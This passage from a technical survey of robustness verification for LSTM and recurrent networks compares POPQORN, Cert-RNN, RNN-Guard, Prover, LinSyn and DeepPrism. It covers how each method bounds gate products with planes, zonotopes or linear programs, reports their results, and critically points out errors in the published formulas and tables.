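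| Time steps | Radius certified by POPQORN | Radius of a successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The certified radius halves as sequences grow from 4 to 14 steps, although the attack needs a larger change on the longer ones. This suggests that the bounds are getting looser, not that the networks are becoming less robust. A stronger attack might narrow the gap between the certified radius and the smallest change that succeeds. Plain recurrent networks show the same trend, with certified radii of 0.0190 at 4 steps and 0.0083 at 14, so the gate products cannot be the only cause.

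In two further experiments, Ko and colleagues perturbed one element of the sequence at a time and compared the certified radii across positions. For handwritten digits recorded as pen movements, later points usually had larger certified radii than earlier ones. For an LSTM that classifies questions by the type of answer they ask for, the words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location. These are individual examples, and a small certified radius can also reflect a loose bound at that word.

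The method's main weakness is the search for planes. Ryou and colleagues point out that it is slow and may not find the best plane. Their own verifier, Prover, fits planes with small linear programs instead. POPQORN's final test also loses precision. As Ko and colleagues state it, the lower bound on the correct class's score must be at least the upper bound on every other score. In the twelve-neuron example, the proof failed with separate bounds on the scores but succeeded with a bound on their difference.

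### Cert-RNN: formulas for parallel planes

In *Cert-RNN* (2021), Du, Ji and colleagues replaced the search with formulas and the linear bounds with zonotopes. With zonotopes, the lower and upper planes around a product must be parallel. If they are A·x + B·y + C₁ and A·x + B·y + C₂, the product becomes

A·x + B·y + (C₁ + C₂)/2 + e·(C₂ − C₁)/2,

where e is a new shared variable between −1 and 1. Cert-RNN looks for the slopes that make C₂ − C₁ as small as possible.

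Du and colleagues first describe a simple version, Cert-RNN-Pre, which bounds the sigmoid and tanh separately and then their product. The planes that bound a product pq have slopes equal to the midpoints of the ranges of p and q. The lower plane is the average of McCormick's two lower inequalities, and the upper plane is the average of the two upper ones. They are a constant (p₂ − p₁)(q₂ − q₁)/2 apart. This version adds three errors for each gate product of the form σ(x)·tanh(y), one for each activation function and one for the multiplication.

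The full version bounds σ(x)·tanh(y) in one step, with nine cases that depend on whether x and y are positive, negative or of either sign. When x is positive and y can take either sign, for example, the planes depend only on y. Cert-RNN uses the same approach when both can take either sign. On the square from −1 to 1, the resulting planes are 0.381y ± 0.182, with a constant gap of 0.364. The directly fitted planes in the table above have almost the same average gap, but because they can tilt in different directions, their gap falls to 0.134 along the edge x = −1 and rises to 0.574 along x = 1.

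The published formula for positive x and y contains an error. The surface is a saddle near the origin, but the formula uses a tangent plane as the upper bound, as if the surface were concave. When x and y range over [0, 1], the formula gives the plane 0.088x + 0.469y + 0.004. At x = 1, y = 0.69, the plane's height is 0.415, which is below the product's value of 0.437. A verifier that followed the formula literally would not be sound on this square, although the software may handle the case differently.

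Du and colleagues compared the methods on LSTMs that classify MNIST digits. They varied one time step at a time and recorded the smallest certified radius across the time steps. The results below are for cells with 32 units, with times in minutes.

| Time steps | POPQORN radius | Time | Cert-RNN-Pre radius | Time | Cert-RNN radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 46.8 | 0.0132 | 0.9 | 0.0187 | 2.7 |
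| 2 | 0.0147 | 150.0 | 0.0132 | 2.5 | 0.0176 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 551.7 | 0.0071 | 7.6 | 0.0095 | 29.2 |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 1,522.8 | 0.0031 | 20.8 | 0.0056 | 91.0 |

For LSTMs, Cert-RNN improved on POPQORN mainly in speed. It was 17 to 19 times faster, but its radius was only 2 to 4% larger at four and seven steps. The study's headline result, a radius 1.86 times as large, comes from a plain recurrent network with two steps, which has no gate products. Cert-RNN-Pre's radius, which shows how much separate bounding loses in practice, was 29% smaller than Cert-RNN's at one step and 45% smaller at seven.

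Du and colleagues attribute POPQORN's looser bounds to interval arithmetic, which ignores the dependence between neurons. This explanation does not fit Ko and colleagues' derivation, in which POPQORN carries linear bounds back to the inputs and so keeps much of that dependence. The difference may instead come from the lines and planes that the two methods choose.

Text classifiers were much slower to verify. POPQORN needed more than 24 hours to certify an LSTM for changes to a single word. Cert-RNN finished in 2,464 minutes on film reviews and 9,851 minutes on web addresses. Its average certified radius on the film reviews was 0.0080 for the LSTM and 0.0207 for a plain recurrent network. Du and colleagues suspect that errors from the multiplications build up at each step, but the two networks may also differ in their actual robustness.

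Cert-RNN also acknowledges that choosing the smallest gap at each product does not always give the tightest bounds at the output. DeepPoly's area rule has the same difficulty with ReLU. Cert-RNN does not cover GRUs, and like POPQORN, it bounds each class score separately and then compares the bounds.

### RNN-Guard: adding intervals to zonotopes

A guarantee for changes to one time step does not cover an attacker who changes several. Du and colleagues compared the two cases on plain recurrent networks with 32 units. Letting every step vary instead of one reduced the average certified radius from 0.0157 to 0.0126 for sequences of two steps, and from 0.0270 to 0.0127 for sequences of fourteen.

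*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on attacks that change the whole sequence. The paper describes its method as the first certified defence against such attacks, although POPQORN's bounds already allowed every input to vary by ε, and Ko and colleagues used them that way in their MNIST experiment. RNN-Guard's more distinctive contribution is its abstract domain, InterZono, which keeps a zonotope and a box for each set of neurons. The true values must lie in both, so the verifier can use the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds.

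For σ(x)·tanh(y), the zonotope part comes from Cert-RNN's planes. The box uses the smallest and largest possible values of the product. Because the sigmoid is always positive, the product is smallest when y is at its lower end, l_y, and the minimum is

min( σ(l_x)·tanh(l_y), σ(u_x)·tanh(l_y) ).

Both terms are needed because a larger gate value lowers the product when tanh(l_y) is negative and raises it when tanh(l_y) is positive. The maximum uses the upper end of y in the same way. On the square from −1 to 1, Cert-RNN's planes give a lower bound of −0.563 for the product, while the box gives −0.557. The difference is small, but the benefit can grow through the sequence because narrower ranges give tighter planes at every later step.

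The following results are for networks with 32 units that classify the sentiment of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or business reviews from Yelp. The attacker may change every word's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the word. The percentages are of all test examples.

| Network and data | Accuracy, % | Certified with zonotopes, % | Certified with InterZono, % |
|---|---|---|---|
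| LSTM, film reviews | 73.78 | 6.80 | 14.81 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 72.39 | 15.67 | 27.37 |
| GRU, film reviews | 73.49 | 17.38 | 17.83 |
| GRU, Yelp | 71.34 | 21.69 | 22.07 |

Certifying the whole film-review test set took about 74 seconds with either domain, while on Yelp InterZono was about a fifth slower. The LSTMs gained far more than the GRUs, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to LSTMs having more nonlinear functions. Even with InterZono, most correctly classified reviews remained uncertified.

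The share of inputs certified rose much further when the researchers used RNN-Guard's bounds during training, penalising the network for the worst output the bounds allowed. At ε = 0.03, RNN-Guard certified 65.29% of film reviews for an LSTM trained this way, compared with 0.41% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell only from 75.24% to 73.94%. Training with POPQORN's or Cert-RNN's bounds gave certified shares below 1%, but it prepared the network for changes to only a single word, so the test favoured RNN-Guard.

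The drawback was longer training time. One pass through the film reviews took 3,487 seconds instead of 9.4, and one pass through the larger Yelp collection took almost 13 hours instead of 140 seconds.

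## Fitting bounding planes with small linear programs

POPQORN uses gradient descent to find each bounding plane, which must stay on the correct side of a curved surface throughout the search. Prover, Ryou and colleagues' LSTM verifier, splits this into two easier steps. It fits a plane to the surface at a finite number of sampled points, then moves the plane up or down until it is valid on the whole rectangle. An early version of the method, named R2, appeared in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020).

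Prover fits each bounding plane by solving a separate linear program (LP) whose only unknowns are the plane's three coefficients. This LP is far smaller than the LP for a whole network. Prover then traces the planes back to the inputs by back-substitution, as DeepPoly does with its lines.

### The same idea with one variable

The approach comes from DeepG, a method that Balunović, Baader and colleagues described in 2019 in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. DeepG bounds the brightness of each pixel while an image is rotated, shifted or resized. For a rotation, the brightness depends on the angle through sines, cosines and an interpolation between neighbouring pixels. DeepG treats the brightness as a single function of the angle and fits one line below it and one above.

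For one pixel of a handwritten digit, the angle φ ranges from 0 to π/4, and DeepG samples five angles:

| Angle φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The best line below these five points is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which passes through the first and the last. Between the samples, the true brightness drops below this line in places. DeepG computes that the line is too high by at most about 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, and lowers it by their sum, about 0.10. The resulting line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

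DeepG, which bounds the whole calculation at once, certified 90% of images for shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel. Balunović and colleagues also built a version that bounds each operation separately with linear inequalities, and it certified 14%. Bounding σ(x)·tanh(y) one operation at a time similarly adds up the errors from the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication.

### Fitting a plane to sampled points

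To find a lower plane for σ(x)·tanh(y), Prover first computes concrete bounds for x and y by back-substitution. These give the rectangle on which the plane has to be valid. It then samples points (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) uniformly from the rectangle, 100 of them in the experiments, and computes the product at each one. The LP is to minimise

Σₖ ( σ(xₖ)·tanh(yₖ) − (A·xₖ + B·yₖ + C) )

over A, B and C, subject to

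A·xₖ + B·yₖ + C ≤ σ(xₖ)·tanh(yₖ) for every k.

Each term of the sum is the vertical gap between the surface and the plane at one sample. The problem is linear even though the surface is curved, because the sampled values of x, y and the product are constants in the program. For an upper plane, Prover reverses the inequalities and the sign of the gap. For σ(x)·y, it replaces tanh(yₖ) with yₖ.

The products in the sum do not depend on the plane, so minimising the total gap is the same as making the plane as high as possible at the average position of the samples. With many uniform samples, this position is close to the centre of the rectangle. The inequalities keep the plane from rising indefinitely. Since there are three unknowns, the best plane usually touches the surface at three of the sampled points.

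An LP of this size takes very little time to solve, and a solver finds its true optimum, which gradient descent may miss. Prover needs one LP per plane, or 2,688 for the LSTM mentioned earlier, and solves them with Gurobi, a commercial solver. In Ryou and colleagues' comparison, Prover took 65 seconds and POPQORN took 2,160.

The fitted plane may still cross the surface between the samples or near the edge of the rectangle, especially at the corners. A small rectangle at one corner, with sides a tenth as long as those of the full rectangle, covers 1% of the area, so the probability that 100 uniform samples all miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Prover therefore needs to find the worst violation exactly.

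### How far to move the plane

Let V(x, y) be the height of the fitted plane minus the height of the surface. A lower plane is valid if V is never positive on the rectangle. If v is the largest value of V there, lowering C by v gives the highest valid plane with slopes A and B. The choice of samples can still lead to poor slopes, but it cannot make the final plane unsound.

The largest violation is never negative, because the fitted plane always touches the surface at at least one sample. Otherwise, the solver could raise the plane slightly and reduce every gap. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues prove this for the lines in DeepG in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), and the same argument applies to planes.

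To find v, Prover uses Fermat's theorem, which states that the derivative of a smooth function is zero at any maximum in the interior of its domain. A maximum of V on the rectangle must therefore be at a corner, at a point on an edge where the derivative along that edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. For σ(x)·tanh(y), each of these points either has a formula or solves a polynomial equation.

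The corners need no calculation beyond evaluating V four times. On an edge where x has the constant value k, the slope in y is zero if

σ(k)·(1 − tanh²(y)) = B, so tanh(y) = ±√(1 − B/σ(k)).

On an edge where y has the constant value k, the slope in x is zero if

σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)) = A/tanh(k),

which is a quadratic equation in σ(x). Each edge therefore contributes at most two points, and often none, because the solutions can be complex or lie beyond the ends of the edge. If A or B is zero, an edge can be flat along its whole length in special cases, but then its corners already give the right value.

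In the interior, both conditions apply at once. With s = σ(x) and t = tanh(y), they are

s(1 − s)t = A and s(1 − t²) = B.

The second equation gives t² = 1 − B/s. Squaring the first and inserting this expression gives

s(1 − s)²(s − B) = A²,

and multiplying out the brackets gives

s⁴ − (2 + B)s³ + (1 + 2B)s² − Bs − A² = 0.

A quartic equation has at most four real roots, which a standard routine can compute. Each root between σ(l_x) and σ(u_x) gives a value of x, and the corresponding y follows from t.

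Squaring the first equation introduces extra solutions, at which s(1 − s)t equals −A instead of A. Those inside the rectangle are harmless, because the shift is the largest value of V on a list of points that includes the true maximum, and V cannot exceed that maximum anywhere in the rectangle. Prover only has to discard points outside the rectangle. Keeping one could make the shift larger than necessary, although the plane would still be sound. Missing a genuine root would be worse, because the plane could then remain partly above the surface.

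As an example, suppose that an LP proposes 0.15x + 0.30y + 0.10 as an upper plane for σ(x)·tanh(y), with x and y both in [0.4, 1.6]. The quartic is

s⁴ − 2.30s³ + 1.60s² − 0.30s − 0.0225 = 0,

and its roots are about −0.057, 0.470, 0.735 and 1.151. A sigmoid can't be negative or greater than 1, which rules out the first and last. The root 0.470 corresponds to x = −0.12, outside the square. The remaining root gives x ≈ 1.02 and y ≈ 1.02. There the product is 0.565 and the plane's height is only 0.558. The plane is above the surface at all the corner and edge points, so this is the worst violation, and raising C from 0.10 to 0.107 makes the plane valid.

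The product σ(x)·y is simpler because its surface is saddle-shaped at every point. Subtracting it from a plane does not change this, so any interior point where both slopes of V are zero is a saddle point. V rises in some directions from such a point, so its maximum must be on an edge.

On the two edges where x is constant, V is linear in y, so its maximum is at a corner. Prover therefore needs to check only the four corners and at most two points on each of the other two edges.

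With the plane 0.5y on the square from −1 to 1, V = y(0.5 − σ(x)) has a saddle at the origin, where V and both of its slopes are zero. V is 0.231 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and −0.231 at the other two. Checking only the interior point would suggest that the plane is a valid lower bound, but it has to move down by 0.231 to be one.

These formulas assume exact arithmetic. A computer finds the roots only approximately, so a strict guarantee would have to allow for rounding, as DeepPoly does with its lines.

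### When the worst violation has no formula

Prover can calculate the shift this way because an LSTM uses only two kinds of product. DeepG has no such formula for a rotating pixel, so it uses a search. It divides the range of angles into pieces and computes V at the middle of each one. To this value it adds half the piece's width times a bound on the slope of V, which gives an upper bound on V over the whole piece. DeepG repeatedly splits the piece with the highest upper bound until the highest upper bound is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of a value that V actually reaches. The final line must then move by up to ε more.

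*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) extended sampling and fitting to any activation function for which a user can supply a formula. It solves an LP for a candidate plane, as Prover does, and then estimates the shift with a local minimiser. The minimiser can miss the worst point, so LinSyn passes the result to dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities. dReal splits the rectangle into smaller boxes and tries to prove that the plane is valid on each. If the proof fails, LinSyn adjusts the plane.

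The whole process usually takes less than a hundredth of a second to compute both a lower and an upper bound. On LSTMs for language tasks, LinSyn was at least as accurate as POPQORN and took about as long. Its main advantage is that it can bound a gate even when an unusual function replaces the sigmoid, in which case Prover's quartic equation would no longer be correct.

Cohen and colleagues' Super-DeepG removes both the LP and the search from DeepG. The best line touches one of the sampled points, so Super-DeepG tries each sample as the point of contact and then only has to choose the slope. The other samples limit the slope to an interval, and the best slope is at one end of it. A graphics processor can do this for all pixels at once, and Super-DeepG was up to 526 times faster than DeepG with equivalent precision. The method doesn't apply directly to gate products, because a plane through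 a fixed point still has two slopes to choose.

### The effect of more samples

The more points Prover samples, the closer its planes come to the best possible ones. To state this precisely, let L(A, B, C) be the average gap between the surface and a valid lower plane over the whole rectangle, and let L* be the smallest average gap that any valid lower plane can have. Balunović and colleagues prove for DeepG that, for every δ > 0, there is a number N_δ such that with more than N_δ samples,

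|L(A, B, C) − L*| < δ + ε

with high probability, where ε is the tolerance of the search for the worst violation. Ryou and colleagues give the corresponding guarantee for gate products. Their exact calculation of the shift makes the term ε unnecessary.

The theorem holds because a large uniform sample has points in every sizeable part of the rectangle. As the sample grows, the average gap at the sampled points approaches the average gap over the rectangle, and the worst violation between the points approaches zero. POPQORN's gradient descent has no such guarantee.

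The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't give the number of samples needed for a given δ. Balunović and colleagues measured DeepG's convergence on images rotated by up to 2 degrees and scaled by up to 5%. The average distance in the table is between the lower and upper bounds on a pixel.

| Samples | Tolerance ε | Images certified, % | Time to compute the bounds, seconds | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
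| 100 | 0.1 | 54.8 | 1.1 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 96.5 | 1.2 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 97.8 | 4.9 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 98.2 | 46.1 | 0.005 |

With 100 samples, a more accurate shift raised the share of certified images from 54.8% to 96.5% and took almost no extra time. Using a hundred times as many samples and an even smaller tolerance added less than two percentage points. These results support Prover's use of few samples and an exact shift, although the functions being bounded for pixels and LSTM gates are different, and errors at the gates can grow over many time steps.

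The theorem also covers only one product on one rectangle. If the rectangle is wider than the true ranges of x and y, the best plane on it can still be loose for the values the network reaches. A plane with the smallest average gap also does not necessarily give the best bound on the margin between two classes. Paulsen and Wang describe tightness measured by the average gap as a practical substitute, because measuring a plane's effect on the network's output would involve all the other neurons. The theorem guarantees that the average gap converges, but several planes can share the smallest average gap, and they may not be equally useful.

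### An LSTM cell with one input

The one-cell example from Ryou and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covers a single time step with one input x in [−1.2, 1.2]. The cell has two units. The pre-activations i, g and o all equal x in the first unit and x/2 + 1 in the second. The earlier cell state is zero, so the forget gate has no effect, and each unit computes

c = σ(i)·tanh(g) and h = σ(o)·tanh(c).

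The property to prove is h₂ > h₁ for every x in the range. It holds with a margin of at least 0.10, because h₂ − h₁ is smallest at x = 1.2, where h₂ is 0.537 and h₁ is 0.434.

For a lower plane on h₂, Prover needs the ranges of o₂ and c₂. The range of o₂ is [0.4, 1.6]. The paper gives [−0.79, 0.62] for c₂, but this interval can't be correct, because at x = 1.2,

c₂ = σ(1.6)·tanh(1.6) = 0.832 × 0.922 = 0.767.

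Both factors of c₂ are positive and grow with x, so its true range is [0.227, 0.767]. Back-substitution through the tightest planes gives the slightly wider interval [0.227, 0.831].

The mistake seems to affect only the printed interval. The paper's lower plane for h₂ is 0.04·o₂ + 0.46·c₂ + 0.01, which is valid on the corrected rectangle apart from rounding in the last digit. It would not be valid on the printed rectangle, because at o₂ = 1.6 and c₂ = −0.79 the plane's height is −0.29, well above the product's value of −0.55.

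The proof uses four of the paper's planes:

| Bound | Plane |
|---|---|
| h₂ at least | 0.04·o₂ + 0.46·c₂ + 0.01 |
| c₂ at least | 0.07·i₂ + 0.27·g₂ + 0.09 |
| h₁ at most | −0.09·o₁ + 0.66·c₁ + 0.14 |
| c₁ at most | −0.04·i₁ + 0.38·g₁ + 0.25 |

Since c₂ has a positive coefficient in the lower bound on h₂, back-substitution inserts the lower plane for c₂:

h₂ ≥ 0.04·o₂ + 0.46(0.07·i₂ + 0.27·g₂ + 0.09) + 0.01
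= 0.196(0.5x + 1) + 0.051
= 0.098x + 0.248.

The upper bound on h₁ uses the upper plane for c₁:

h₁ ≤ −0.09x + 0.66(0.34x + 0.25) + 0.14
= 0.134x + 0.305.

Subtracting the two gives

h₂ − h₁ ≥ −0.036x − 0.057 ≥ −0.10.

The lower bound on h₂ − h₁ is lowest at x = 1.2, where it is −0.10. The paper gives −0.11 because of small errors in its constants. Neither bound proves that h₂ is greater than h₁, even though the true minimum of the difference is about +0.10. Most of the gap comes from h₂, which the planes bound below by 0.366 at x = 1.2, while its true value there is 0.537.

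The upper plane for c₁ in this example is not optimal, although Ryou and colleagues describe the bounds as optimal. The plane 0.120·i₁ + 0.227·g₁ + 0.225 is also valid when i₁ and g₁ are both between −1.2 and 1.2, and its average height is 0.225, compared with 0.25 for theirs. Recomputing all the planes to have the smallest average gap improves the final bound only to −0.06, so the proof still fails.

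The lower plane for h₂ causes the failure. On its rectangle, o₂ and c₂ are both positive, and the sigmoid and tanh both curve downward. A lower plane is therefore valid whenever it is no higher than the surface at the four corners. The best planes pass through the surface at two opposite corners, (0.4, 0.831) and (1.6, 0.227), but they can tilt around the line between these corners. The centre of the rectangle is on that line, so tilting the plane does not change its height there or its average gap from the surface.

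The plane can be tilted until it also touches the surface at (0.4, 0.227), where both quantities are small, or the other way until it touches at (1.6, 0.831) instead. The paper's plane touches at the first point and is furthest from the surface at the second, which is close to the values that o₂ and c₂ take at x = 1.2, where the margin is smallest. The table compares the bounds at x = 1.2.

| Planes | h₂ at least | h₁ at most | h₂ − h₁ at least |
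|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.366 | 0.466 | −0.10 |
| Recomputed, with h₂ ≥ 0.043·o₂ + 0.454·c₂ + 0.013 | 0.373 | 0.434 | −0.06 |
| Recomputed, with h₂ ≥ 0.132·o₂ + 0.631·c₂ − 0.169 | 0.446 | 0.434 | +0.01 |
| True values | 0.537 | 0.434 | +0.10 |

The last of the three sets of planes proves the property, because its bound on the difference is also positive at x = −1.2 and is linear in between. Its plane for h₂ has the same average gap as the one in the row above, so the LP's objective does not favor either plane. With random samples, the average position of the points falls slightly to one side of the line between the two corners, and which side it falls on can determine which plane the solver returns. Prover can repair the failed proof by combining several candidate planes, using weights that it learns from the margin.

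## What the linear program should minimise

Prover's LP minimises the average gap between a plane and the surface. In the one-cell example, two planes tied on this measure, but only one led to a proof. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepPrism, a verifier whose objective also depends on how steeply the planes tilt.

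### DeepPrism's objective

The lower and upper planes and four vertical sides above the edges of the rectangle enclose a solid that contains the surface of the gate product. It looks like a box with a slanted top and bottom. DeepPrism is designed to make both the solid's volume and its surface area small.

Let U be the height of the upper plane at the centre of the rectangle and L the height of the lower plane there. The volume is the area of the rectangle times U − L:

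V = (u_x − l_x)·(u_y − l_y)·(U − L).

The surface area is harder to include, because the areas of the slanted faces involve square roots, which an LP cannot handle. DeepPrism replaces it with the differences in height between each plane's corners and its centre. If z₁ to z₄ are the corner heights of the upper plane and z₅ to z₈ those of the lower plane, the sum of these differences is

D = |z₁ − U| + … + |z₄ − U| + |z₅ − L| + … + |z₈ − L|.

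The LP then minimises

α·(U − L) + (1 − α)·D,

where the weight α is between 0 and 1. Absolute values are not linear, but an LP can represent |z| with an extra variable that must be at least z and at least −z.

Lin and colleagues chose the weight by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one that gave the highest average lower bound on the margin. This was 0.674, which they interpret as a slight preference for volume. They do not specify the inputs, network or radius used in this search, or say whether the later tests used different inputs.

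### The volume term is not new

Lin and colleagues criticise Prover for fitting the two planes separately, but their formulas do not support their claim that minimising the volume makes the planes work together.

With many samples, minimising U − L has the same effect as Prover's two LPs, which make L as large and U as small as possible. Before introducing sampling, Ryou and colleagues state Prover's goal as minimising the volume between the plane and the surface.

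The two objectives differ only when the number of samples is finite. Prover uses the average position of its 100 random points, while DeepPrism uses the exact centre, which removes one source of randomness. The constraints still depend on which points are chosen, because an ordinary LP can include only finitely many of them.

Solving for both planes in one LP with six unknowns gives the same solutions as solving a separate LP with three unknowns for each plane, because each constraint involves only one plane and the objective is the sum of a part for the upper plane and a part for the lower one. The only substantial change from Prover is D, which penalises tilt.

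### How strong the penalty is

The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation that Lin and colleagues do not make. For a plane with slopes A and B, let

a = |A|·(u_x − l_x)/2 and b = |B|·(u_y − l_y)/2.

These are the changes in height from the centre to the middle of an edge in each direction. Two of the corners differ from the centre by a + b and the other two by |a − b|, so the plane adds

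2(a + b) + 2|a − b| = 4·max(a, b)

to D. Write m for max(a, b).

Tilting a lower plane can raise its centre, but only by a limited amount. Let f_min be the lowest value of the product on the rectangle. Where the product takes this value, the plane's height is at least L − a − b, and so at least L − 2m. The plane must not be above the surface there, which gives

L ≤ f_min + 2m.

A flat plane has L = f_min, so tilting it improves the volume term by at most 2αm and worsens the rest of the objective by 4(1 − α)m. Tilting can therefore lower the objective only if 2α > 4(1 − α), which means α > 2/3. The same argument applies to the upper plane. For any smaller α, the LP returns two flat planes at the product's minimum and maximum, which is ordinary interval arithmetic.

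The reported weight of 0.674 is just above this threshold, so it is close to the strongest penalty that still allows any tilt, rather than a slight preference for volume. At this weight, a tilt is worthwhile only if it raises the centre by at least 1.93m, and the most it could raise it is 2m.

The table shows the results of applying the published formula to σ(x)·tanh(y) for x and y in [−1, 1]. The upper planes mirror the lower ones.

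| Weight α | Lower plane | Average gap | D | Objective at α = 0.674 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | −0.557 | 1.114 | 0 | 0.751 |
| 0.674 | −0.154x + 0.154y − 0.249 | 0.498 | 1.232 | 0.737 |
| 1, no penalty | −0.110x + 0.270y − 0.177 | 0.354 | 2.160 | 0.943 |

The average gap with the penalty is 0.674, which is 41% larger than without it. Flat planes score almost as well on the objective, even though their gap is more than twice 0.674.

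The true surface area would penalise tilt much less than D does. A slanted face has √(1 + A² + B²) times the area of the rectangle below it, and for the plane in the last row this factor is only 1.042. Lin and colleagues prove that the area lies between two increasing linear functions of the corner differences, but the two measures are still not interchangeable in an objective, because for small slopes the extra area grows roughly with the square of the slope, while D grows in proportion to the slope.

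The one-cell example shows how the penalty can make a bound worse. With any weight between 0.8 and 1, DeepPrism's objective would choose the flatter of the two tied lower planes for h₂, and the proof fails with that plane. At a weight of 0.674, the objective gives an even flatter plane, about 0.043·o₂ + 0.086·c₂ + 0.096. At x = 1.2, this plane gives h₂ a lower bound of only 0.23, even with the true value of c₂. The true value of h₁ there is 0.434, so the proof fails by at least 0.20.

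### Why flatter planes might still help

A plane with a small average gap can have a poor minimum. For example, the lower line for tanh(y) on [−2, 0] with the smallest average gap is the tangent at y = −1, which falls to −1.18 at y = −2, although tanh never goes below −1. A flat line at −0.964 is much further from the curve on average but gives a tighter concrete bound. With the tangent, DeepPoly's domain invariant requires it to record −1.18 as the lower bound, which in an LSTM widens the rectangles for later gates.

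Zhang and colleagues added a flat box to zonotopes in RNN-Guard, and this roughly doubled the certified share on one LSTM, which suggests that this effect matters. But RNN-Guard keeps both descriptions, while DeepPrism has to use a single compromise between them.

Smaller slopes also reduce the effect of earlier errors. If the lower bound on y is 0.1 too low, back-substitution multiplies this error by the plane's slope in y. On the square above, the error then lowers the bound on the product by 0.027 without the penalty and by 0.015 with DeepPrism's plane. This difference can add up over many time steps. But a flatter plane also retains less of the product's dependence on earlier neurons, and that dependence allows terms to cancel.

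Transformers offer related evidence, since their attention layers also multiply varying quantities. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* describes two families of adjustable linear bounds for a product: one takes tangents to quadratic bounds, and the other interpolates between linear bounds from earlier work. Both gave better results than a method regarded as optimal for a mean gap, and in interval analysis the advantage grew with the depth of the network. This supports considering more than the average gap, but it does not support DeepPrism's particular penalty.

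### Results with one pair of planes per product

Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism with Prover and RNN-Guard on LSTMs for images, speech and text. For MNIST, they drew 100 random test images, skipped any that the network misclassified, and counted any proof that took over 120 seconds as a failure. The table gives the certified shares at ε = 0.012 when each verifier uses one pair of planes per product.

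| Time steps | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard, % | Prover, % | DeepPrism, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism certified the most images on every network. Its lead over Prover was 38 points on the smallest network and 39 on the one with seven time steps, but only 7 on each of the two wider networks. DeepPrism took 11 to 22% longer than Prover, even though it solved one LP per product instead of two.

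The 38-point lead may partly reflect an unusually low result for Prover. In Ryou and colleagues' tests at ε = 0.01, Prover with single planes certified 89% of images for one layer, 73% for two and 65% for three. In the comparison with DeepPrism, Prover certified fewer images on the one-layer network than on the two-layer one. The percentages are not directly comparable because the networks and radii differ, but the reversed order is unexpected.

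The speech results are much closer. DeepPrism's largest gain over Prover was 2 points on Google Speech Commands, a collection of short spoken words, and 3 points on recordings of spoken digits. Differences this small on about a hundred examples are weak evidence of any improvement. On film reviews, DeepPrism certified 84% to Prover's 77% at ε = 0.05 and 59% to Prover's 48% at ε = 0.07, but its lead at larger radii was at most 5 points.

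The comparison with RNN-Guard on film reviews is doubtful. Lin and colleagues report certified shares of 51, 39, 27, 11 and 0% for RNN-Guard on film reviews as the perturbation grows, and the same five numbers for spoken digits. Two of RNN-Guard's running times for film reviews, 57.12 and 59.27 seconds, also appear in the results for Google Speech Commands. At least some of these entries are probably copying errors.

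The study also does not report results for DeepPrism with a weight of 1, which would keep the exact centre but remove the penalty. Without that comparison, the experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from flatter planes and how much from replacing the samples' average position with the centre. Some of the gain may also come from tuning, since Lin and colleagues tuned the weight to raise the margin, while Prover's objective has no such setting.

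### Several planes per bound

DeepPrism and Prover can also fit candidate planes on different parts of the rectangle and combine them with weights learned from the margin. DeepPrism's advantage then almost disappears. Lin and colleagues found that it certified slightly more inputs than Prover but took longer. They explain that dividing the rectangle weakens the effect of the LP's objective. A fixed penalty on tilt helps less once the verifier can adjust each bound's tilt to suit the property.

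How the verifier divides the rectangle can matter more than the objective. The following results are for DeepPrism on MNIST at ε = 0.020, with four time steps.

| Units | Layers | Four triangles, % | Four rectangles, % | Nine rectangles, % | Sixteen rectangles, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 32 | 2 | 20 | 54 | 57 | 64 |
| 32 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 64 | 1 | 25 | 28 | 34 | 38 |
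| 128 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 34 | 38 |

A finer division helped the two-layer network most and did not help the one-layer network with 32 units. Four rectangles and four triangles provide the same number of candidate planes, so the increase from 20 to 54% must come from the shape of the parts. The direction of the cut also mattered, since halving the rectangle gave 7% in one direction and 28% in the other.

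A plane's average height over any part equals its height at that part's centroid. Apart from the penalty on tilt, each part's LP therefore maximises or minimises the plane's height at a different point, so the verifier has more tilts to choose from. Lin and colleagues suggest instead that rectangles cover the region more evenly and reduce errors near its boundary. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between the one-layer and two-layer networks.

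The three-layer network shows a larger benefit at a smaller radius. At ε = 0.014, DeepPrism certified 49% of images with four triangles, 71% with four rectangles and 83% with sixteen. Finer division also raised the certified share on film reviews at ε = 0.09, from 56% with four triangles to 69% with sixteen rectangles, and on Google Speech Commands at the smallest perturbation, from 52% to 67%.

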